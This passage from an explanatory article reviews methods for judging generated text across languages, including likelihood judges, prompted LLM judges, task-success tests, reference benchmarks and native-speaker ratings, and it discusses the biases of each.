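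The same thing happened with multilingual models. BLOOM's documented training data contains no Russian, yet Russian had the best perplexity of the four languages tested. Chinese made up 18% of the data, second only to English among the four, but had the worst score per character and per byte. Ranking the languages by total score matched their shares of the training data.

*Apples to Apples?* also answers the objection about paraphrases. The researchers repeated the German test with only the two translations, because a heavy paraphrase often changes what a sentence says. For example, "Can you play chess?" might be a question about whether there is a board in the house. Measured by total surprisal, English was easier than German with either translation, even when they used the lower-scoring one for every sentence. Measured by perplexity, which language was easier could depend on the translation,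 especially with larger vocabularies. Rankings were unstable with 100 or fewer sentences and settled at around 500.

They concede that adding the paraphrases could have put the easiest German set below English. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Totals give a stable ranking over several hundred ordinary translations, at least for the one pair of languages tested. That doesn't mean the translations carry equal information, and a stable ranking can still put the worse judge first.

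The researchers accept that their proposal assumes languages encode roughly the same amount of information, which linguists dispute. They argue that any remaining difference reflects the languages and not an arbitrary engineering choice. This is a reasonable defence when measuring how hard each language is for a model. But in a test of whether a generator writes better Finnish or Hindi, a difference between the languages distorts the result as much as a difference between tokenizers.

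### Equal training data, unequal judges

The Goldfish team used byte premiums to train each language's models on about the same amount of content. Even so, *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) provides evidence that models for different languages don't give equally good writing equal scores.

The study is about word order. English and Finnish usually put the verb between the subject and the object, while Hindi and Japanese put it last. The researchers took the 68 languages that have Goldfish models in all four standard sizes and scored the FLORES sentences in bits per English character, which here has the same meaning as in the table above. Each cell gives the median for a group of languages.

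| Usual word order | Languages | 5 MB | 10 MB | 100 MB | 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb, object | 32 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
| Subject, object, verb | 22 | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| Verb, subject, object | 3 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 1.64 | 1.42 |
| No dominant order | 11 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

The two large groups had the same median with 5 MB of training text, but with 1 GB the verb-last languages needed about 10% more bits for the same content. A difference between judges could be nearly as large as the difference an evaluator is trying to detect, such as the 12% by which System A's text scored above human text in the invented Swahili example. The difference between judges is also largest for the 1 GB models, which are otherwise the best judges.

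Word order is probably not the cause. Arzt and colleagues also trained models of the same design on artificial languages whose sentences differed only in the order of their parts. With 10 MB of text, the languages with the verb in the middle were the hardest, which is the opposite of the result for real languages with 1 GB of text.

Verb-last languages differ from the others in many ways. In FLORES, 71% of them use a non-alphabetic script, compared with 19% of verb-middle languages, and researchers have built fewer data sets and tools for verb-last languages. The team tried to separate these influences with a statistical model that included word complexity, the resources available for each language, and the share of its training text that came from one large web crawl. With all three included, the average gap between the groups was no longer significant. The gap still grew with more training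 text, but by about a fifth less. Among languages with alphabetic scripts, the gap at 1 GB was smaller, at 0.06 bits, but only seven of those languages put the verb last.

The researchers suspect that scores differ between languages because the quality of the training data differs. A model learns more from a gigabyte of clean, varied text than from a gigabyte of product listings and badly formatted pages, and byte premiums correct only for quantity. The researchers had no direct measure of quality, so this is a guess. The test sentences are mostly translations, which may also be more natural in some languages than in others.

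In 2025, two members of the Goldfish team, Arnett and Bergen, compared languages that build long words from many parts, such as Finnish and Turkish, with languages that don't. Other monolingual models had shown higher perplexity for the first group. With the Goldfish models the difference was no longer significant, and they concluded that unequal amounts of training data had caused the earlier difference. Poelman and colleagues object that the two comparisons also used different languages, tokenizers and models, any of which could explain the change. The p-value with the Goldfish models was 0.077, which means a gap at least that large would turn up about once in 13 tries if there were no real difference. This is weak evidence of a difference rather than evidence that there is none. A cleaner test would train two models per language, one with the correction for bytes and one without, and keep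 everything else the same.

### Comparisons that survive

Several comparisons remain possible.

- **Two judges on the same text.** Poelman and de Lhoneux consider this fair if both models use the same tokenizer, and potentially fair with different tokenizers if the scores are per character. It shows which model predicts the text better, so it can help an evaluator choose a judge.
- **Two systems in one language under one judge.** The script, the tokenizer and the judge's training are the same for both. The precautions from the previous section still apply, because the two systems write different texts.
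- **The order of systems in each language.** If System A is closer to human text than System B in both Finnish and Hindi, the evaluator can report that A came closer in both. Counting languages in this way needs no common unit, but averaging the margins would.
- **Each language's gap from its own human baseline.** This is the only one of the four that says anything about whether a generator is better in Finnish or in Hindi, and it needs the most assumptions.

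An invented example shows the difficulty with gaps.

| | Finnish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, bits per character | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Generated text, bits per character | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Difference as a percentage | 10% | 8% |
| Standard deviation of human texts | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Hindi has the larger gap in bits per character but the smaller gap as a percentage or in standard deviations. The percentage is better than the raw difference because it doesn't depend on the script. Switching from characters to bytes divides the human and generated scores by about the same number, which leaves the percentage nearly unchanged. A gap in standard deviations doesn't depend on the script either, but it does depend on how varied the human texts are. If the Hindi collection mixes news with poetry, its standard deviation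 will be large and every gap will look small.

An evaluator who compares percentages still has to assume that the human texts are equally good examples of the same kind of writing. If the Finnish baseline consists of edited newspaper articles and the Hindi one of forum posts, the gaps measure different things. The evaluator also has to assume that neither judge's training data included much of its baseline.

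The comparison also assumes that the two judges are equally sensitive to bad writing. A judge that scored text only by how common each word is would give a sentence and a shuffled version of it identical scores, so a generator that produced shuffled sentences would have no gap. Real judges model much more than word frequency, but a weaker one will still miss more mistakes. A small gap in Hindi could therefore mean that the generator writes well or that the judge fails to detect bad writing. Subtracting the baseline doesn't correct for missed mistakes, because it only removes penalties that the judge applies equally to human and generated text.

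An evaluator could check each judge's sensitivity by damaging human texts. If deleting one word in fifty raises the Finnish judge's score by 4% and the Hindi judge's by 2%, the Hindi judge is about half as sensitive to this fault, and a gap of 5% in Hindi may be as serious as one of 10% in Finnish. But the same damage isn't equally bad in every language. Scrambling the words does less harm where word order is flexible. Grammatical errors are even harder to match across languages. *Apples to Apples?* points out that Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, while Swahili has about ten noun classes.

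Scoring every language with one multilingual model would remove some of the differences, since the weights and tokenizer would be the same. Poelman and de Lhoneux think comparisons between languages are then somewhat easier to justify, because the model has learned from all of them together. However, the BLOOM results show that such a model scores text much more harshly in languages it saw less of in training, and it may also give better scores to English-like sentences. Prompted judges avoid the problem of units by grading every language on the same scale, but they may not apply that scale equally.

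### When the texts are not translations of each other

Parallel text is useful for comparing judges. Suppose the Finnish judge assigns a total of 130,000 bits to 1,000 human-written passages, and the Hindi judge assigns 143,000 bits to Hindi passages with the same content. The evaluator might then reduce all Hindi totals by 9% to correct for the difference. This would work on average for passages like those in the test. If they were news reports, the same correction might not work for children's stories, where the gap between the judges could be larger or absent.

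The texts a generator writes in different languages aren't parallel. If asked for a story about a market day in Finnish and then in Hindi, it will write two different stories. If the Finnish story totals 700 bits and the Hindi one 600, the difference may be only because the Finnish story contains more events. There is also no English version whose characters can be counted. The evaluator could have both stories translated into English, but the score would then depend on the translator. A 60-bit sentence scores 1.2 bits per English character if the translation has 50 characters, but 1.0 if a wordier translator uses 60.

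Another option is to have the generator translate the same source text into both languages. The outputs should then be parallel, but only if the generator leaves nothing out. Dropping a 15-bit clause reduces a 60-bit sentence to 45 bits, which looks like an improvement, so the evaluator would need a separate check for accuracy. This also tests translation rather than free writing. A generator that writes natural Hindi freely may follow the English too closely when translating.

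Even if the two judges were equally strict and the two prompts perfectly matched, the score would still depend on the generator's own entropy, which can differ by language. A generator trained on little Hindi may keep to a few safe phrases in Hindi but produce more varied Finnish. Its Hindi would then get the lower score because limited training had made it more predictable.

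## Prompted multilingual judges and tests without a judge

Prompting a strong multilingual model from another developer to write a grade avoids some of these problems. The grades are on a fixed scale, so they don't depend on byte counts or tokenizers, and they don't depend directly on the generator's entropy. The prompt can also include the question, the source text or a list of criteria, so the judge can catch a "not" missing from a translation or mark down a fluent paragraph that doesn't answer the question.

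It may or may not also be better at judging how natural the Swahili sounds. No published study seems to have compared a prompted judge and a Goldfish model against the same native speakers, so we have to weigh the evidence on each separately.

### Grading with criteria

For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 81,014 ratings from native speakers of 47 language varieties. Models wrote two answers to each of 6,423 prompts, and at least three people rated each pair from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, how well the tone suited the place, and accuracy about local matters.

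Eight models then graded the answers in a held-out test set, using a written description of each grade. The researchers checked how often each model agreed with people about which of two answers was better, or whether the two were equal. The models agreed with people on 37% to 45% of pairs when they graded one answer at a time, and on 50% to 59% when they saw both answers together. Random guessing would give 33%. Seeing a second answer helped more than the written descriptions did. Extra training on the human ratings raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement from 56% to 63%. Current models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what a prompted judge can do now.

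The judges were weakest on local facts, even though assessing content is supposed to be their advantage. For one trained judge, agreement ranged from 38% in Bengali to 82% in Turkish. But each language variety had only about 38 test pairs, so chance could explain most of that range.

Judges can also exaggerate an improvement. The team trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write answers that one of their judges would grade highly. In ten languages, the average grade rose by 0.86 points according to the trained Llama judge, but by only 0.36 according to native speakers. The judge preferred the old answer in 10% of comparisons, while people preferred it in 35%. The Llama judge was trained on the same ratings as the judge used to train Qwen, so the two may make the same mistakes. However, grades from GPT-4.1, which was not trained on those ratings, rose even more, by 1.16 points across all 47 varieties.

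### The same content gets different grades

The *MENLO* answers differed between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) instead gave evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using translations they describe as professional. Four prompted judges graded the answers from 1 to 5. Four reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training, also scored them.

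The prompted judges' average grade was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.51 in Greek, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models showed a stronger pattern, in which languages with less web text tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.81). The researchers also tested two newer prompted judges on two sets of questions. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1 mini, and 0.7 and 1.3 points for Qwen3-32B.

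Researchers often miss this bias because they check evaluators by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the better of two answers gets the higher score. Suppose a judge gives a good English answer 3.6 and a bad one 2.8, but adds half a point to everything in Hindi. The same answers in Hindi then score 4.1 and 3.3. The judge ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect. But a filter that accepts every answer above 3 will reject the bad answer in English and accept it in Hindi.

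With one cutoff for all languages, the reward models' acceptance rates differed between languages by up to about 43 percentage points. On safety questions, one reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

Zhou and colleagues measured these differences on the worse answer of each pair, so the higher scores could arise because evaluators score all answers in some languages higher or because they miss more faults in those languages. If they miss more faults, pairwise accuracy should also fall in those languages, and it did fall to some extent. On ordinary chat questions, the same reward model ranked 99% of English pairs correctly but only 83% of Hindi pairs and 74% of Hebrew pairs.

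The researchers suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain, so they calculated each answer's total surprisal under the language model from which each reward model was built. Languages with higher totals tended to get higher scores (rank correlation 0.81). But within a single language, more surprising chat answers tended to get lower scores, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

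Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. The correction requires knowing the text's language, which is hard to determine for mixed text. When Hindi content was inside an English frame, a language detector labelled 44% of the texts as English. The filter applied the English cutoff to those texts, which raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

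All 23 languages have a fair amount of text online, and the paper's classification puts Hindi in the top group. The results may therefore not extend to Swahili, and are even less likely to extend to Tok Pisin. A generator whose grades average 3.7 in Hindi and 3.2 in Italian may write equally well in both. Grading human texts in each language would provide a baseline, though with the same limits as for likelihood judges.

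### Agreement across languages

An average can hide inconsistency in individual verdicts. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges the same content in several languages and measured how often the verdicts matched. The study covered five tasks and 25 languages. The measure was Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

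A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The statistic is normally used for several people rating the same items, but here the "raters" were one judge working in different languages.

The paper reports an average kappa of about 0.3, but its published results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

These figures are hard to interpret because every answer in the test was a correct reference answer. A perfect judge would have accepted all of them, so chance agreement was very high for the better judges. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading questions. At that rate, its verdicts in two languages would match 95.4% of the time by chance. Its kappa of 0.14 means that they matched about 96.1% of the time, so the low kappa is little evidence that the judge was erratic.

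The results for maths problems are more worrying. Llama 3.3 accepted only 64% of the correct solutions across languages including Swahili. Its verdicts on the same solution in two languages matched 59% of the time, compared with 54% by chance (a kappa of 0.10). Whether it accepted a solution in one language therefore had little to do with whether it accepted the same solution in another.

Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was a model built for multilingual use. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on the reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32. Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among three open models. For yes-or-no verdicts, the vote was usually much more consistent than the worst of the three, but it beat the best one on only two of the five tasks. All the models are now old, so the method is more useful than the numbers.

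### Surface and discourse in three related languages

A judge might grade grammar consistently across languages but not whether a conversation makes sense. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tested this with Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Six models wrote customer-support conversations in each language from the same specifications, such as the industry and the type of problem. GPT-5 mini then graded 100 conversations from each model in each language.

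The researchers ranked the six models in each language and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both languages minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. They report values of at least 0.70 between the three languages for grammar, readability and fluency, but for coherence only −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judges can compare surface quality across languages but not coherence.

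The coherence result doesn't match the average grades in the same paper. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 have the two highest averages in all three languages, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and then Mixtral. Only the order within the top two and the bottom two changes. Tau calculated from these averages is at least 0.8 for every pair of languages. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, so its coherence figures are weak evidence that judges fail at this task. Many of the grades were also close to the maximum of 3, which makes the best models hard to separate.

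The evidence of instability is better for another discourse measure, how well the judge could recover the original specifications from the conversation. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.62 in Estonian and 0.34 in Finnish, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.36 in Estonian and 0.62 in Finnish. But the generators may have followed the same specifications better in some languages than in others, and Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't rule out real differences between the conversations.

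Three native speakers of Estonian also read 100 of the conversations and rated most of them as coherent, but they often found the language unnatural, with an overly formal tone and phrases that seemed translated from English. Comparisons like this are the most direct way to check a judge, and many researchers skip them in the languages where they are most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used prompted judges in such settings. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight papers had no check, including one that used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text. Fifteen used judges from a single model family, so their results may be affected by the self-preference and family bias described earlier.

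### How fluent a judge has to be

Many models understand a language better than they write it. Samuel and colleagues used one such model, Mistral Nemo, as the judge when they trained their Norwegian chatbot. They started with a model already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. It wrote several answers to each prompt, Mistral Nemo graded them, and training made the higher-graded answers more likely. For comparison, the team trained another copy of the starting model on answers machine-translated from English.

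When native speakers compared fluency, the chatbot easily beat its judge. Its win rate against the model trained on translations was 67.5%, counting a tie as half a win, or roughly 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses per 100 comparisons.

The researchers then repeated the training with seven other judges and measured fluency with their automatic scorer. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39% to 84%, but the chatbots trained with them all scored between 92% and 94%. There was almost no correlation (0.07) between a judge's fluency and that of its chatbot.

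This shows that a judge doesn't have to write a language well to help train a model that does, but not that such a judge can recognise fluent writing. The prompt covered qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, not fluency, and included a good English answer for comparison. The chatbot learned only from its own Norwegian answers, which were already fluent, so the grades could do little damage to its style. The lack of correlation fits this explanation.

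All eight judges also understood Norwegian well, scoring between 86% and 92% on a reading test, so the study can't show how well a judge would grade in a language it barely understands. To grade fluency, a judge has to notice what a native speaker would find unnatural. A model might be able to do this in a language it writes badly, but an evaluator would have to check its grades against native speakers' judgments.

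### Counting completed tasks

Another approach is to skip grading and test whether the generator's text communicates well enough to get a task done. *MuG-Eval* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives two copies of the same model different information and requires them to communicate in the target language on three kinds of task. The score is the share of tasks they complete.

- **Twenty questions.** One copy knows a secret word. The other has a list of 100 candidates and can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify it.
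- **Reading.** One copy has a passage, and the other has a question about it with four possible answers. The second copy can ask up to ten yes-or-no questions before choosing.
- **Code.** One copy describes a short computer program, and the other tries to rebuild it from the description. A set of automatic tests checks whether the new program works.

A language detector checks that the questions and descriptions are in the right language. The method is easy to extend to other languages because the detector covers 2,102 of them and the rest of the scoring needs no knowledge of the language.

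The researchers tested eight models in 30 languages. In the game twenty questions, GPT-4o succeeded 76% of the time in English and 45% on average in ten languages with little text online, including Swahili and Yoruba. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded 72% of the time in English but only 11% in those languages. The scores correlated above 0.75 with three existing multilingual benchmarks, but two of these are multiple-choice tests of understanding or knowledge, so the correlations are only indirect evidence about writing. The study didn't compare the scores with native speakers' ratings.

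A failure doesn't always come from bad writing either. The team read 160 of GPT-4o's conversations in English and Korean. In the reading task, most errors came from the copy that had the passage, which only had to read the questions and reply "yes", "no" or "maybe" in English. That task therefore partly measures comprehension.

The test also depends on the generator again, because the same model writes and reads the text. If a model always uses the Swahili word for "wood" when it means "metal", both copies make the same mistake and can still complete the task, but a Swahili speaker would be misled. Literal translations of English idioms could pass in the same way. The test resembles self-scoring in this respect, although the task provides an outside check that some information got through.

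An evaluator could use the same reader for every generator and choose one from another developer. But the score would then also depend on how well that reader handles the language, and the reader could still share mistakes with some of the generators. Song and colleagues point out that even with a perfect reader, a plain, clumsy text would score the same as an elegant one if both led to the right answer.

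### Comparing answers with model-written references

A third method compares a model's answers with many acceptable answers to the same question. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of this kind for Khmer, the official language of Cambodia. One of the researchers, a native speaker, wrote 50 questions based on the school curriculum. Nine models from different families generated 18,274 reference answers, or about 365 per question.

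The score is the average of three measures. "Fluency" is higher when the answer contains sequences of up to ten written units that are common in the references. "Truthfulness" is the share of the answer covered by three-unit sequences that occur in at least 2% of the references, so despite its name it doesn't check facts. "Helpfulness" checks for keywords that the researchers chose for each question, and it is zero if an essential keyword is missing.

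The first two measures work much like a simple likelihood judge trained on machine-written answers, although no model acts as a judge. An answer that repeated one very common phrase could score well on both and fail only the keyword check. An unnatural expression will raise the score if most of the nine models share it, and a correct but unusual expression will lower the score.

References can also be wrong. In a separate test on 15 of the questions, 58% of the answers from one version of Gemma 4 passed the automatic filters. A researcher judged about half of those they checked to be valid, so about 30% of all the model's answers were both accepted and valid. For a smaller Qwen model, the figure was 2%. These checks didn't cover the benchmark's main collection, so the share of valid references there is unknown.

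Loem and colleagues measured how much the scores depend on which models wrote the references. They compared 19 models, including the nine that wrote the references. When a model's own references counted towards its score, the score rose by up to 0.04, and eight places in the ranking changed. The main ranking therefore leaves out each model's own references.

This doesn't remove the whole advantage, because references by related models still count. In a smaller set with references from four families, replacing a model's references with an outside family's lowered that model's score by 0.03 to 0.05. Replacing another family's references changed it by less than 0.01. Other models from the replaced family also scored lower, especially GPT, Gemini and Claude models. An evaluator could leave out all references from a model's own family, which changed the rankings little. But models from different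 families may still make the same mistakes in Khmer.

To check the scores, the native speaker rated 240 answers by six models without seeing the model names or the scores. The rank correlation between the ratings and the benchmark was 0.94 across the six models, mostly because both separated four leading models from two small ones. When one answer came from each group, the benchmark scores matched the speaker's preference 97% of the time. When both came from leading models, they matched only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark can therefore identify a weak Khmer model, but it isn't much help in choosing between strong ones. The speaker had also written the questions and helped to set the standard for a correct answer, so an independent rater might have agreed less with the benchmark.

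### Native speakers as the standard

Native speakers are the standard for all of these methods, but they disagree with each other. The three Estonian speakers had a kappa of only 0.32 for fluency and 0.39 for coherence. In *MENLO*, agreement was 0.84 on a related measure that also corrects for chance. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but clear instructions probably helped in *MENLO*, where Whitehouse and colleagues gave raters detailed descriptions and examples for each grade. They also used tests to screen out unreliable raters.

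Careful rating also takes a long time. In the Norwegian study, each person spent 15 to 20 hours on 300 pairs of answers, or three to four minutes per pair. That is manageable for checking whether an automatic method works in a language, but it is a lot of time to spend on testing every new model.

| Method | What it measures | Language coverage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual likelihood judge | How closely a text resembles the judge's training text | 350 languages in the Goldfish suite, though many of the models had little training text | Gives better scores to predictable or repetitive text and to the style of its training data |
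| Prompted judge | Any quality that the prompt describes, including content | Any language that the judge understands, but researchers have checked far fewer against native speakers | Favours its own or related models' answers, and grades some languages more generously |
| Task-success test | Whether a reader, usually a copy of the generator, can use the text to complete a task | 30 languages tested by Song and colleagues, with a detector that covers 2,102 | Accepts mistakes that the writer and reader share, and ignores style |
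| Native speakers | How natural a text sounds, and any other quality they can assess | Any language with available speakers, but at a high cost | Differ in taste and dialect, and can miss patterns that appear only across many texts |
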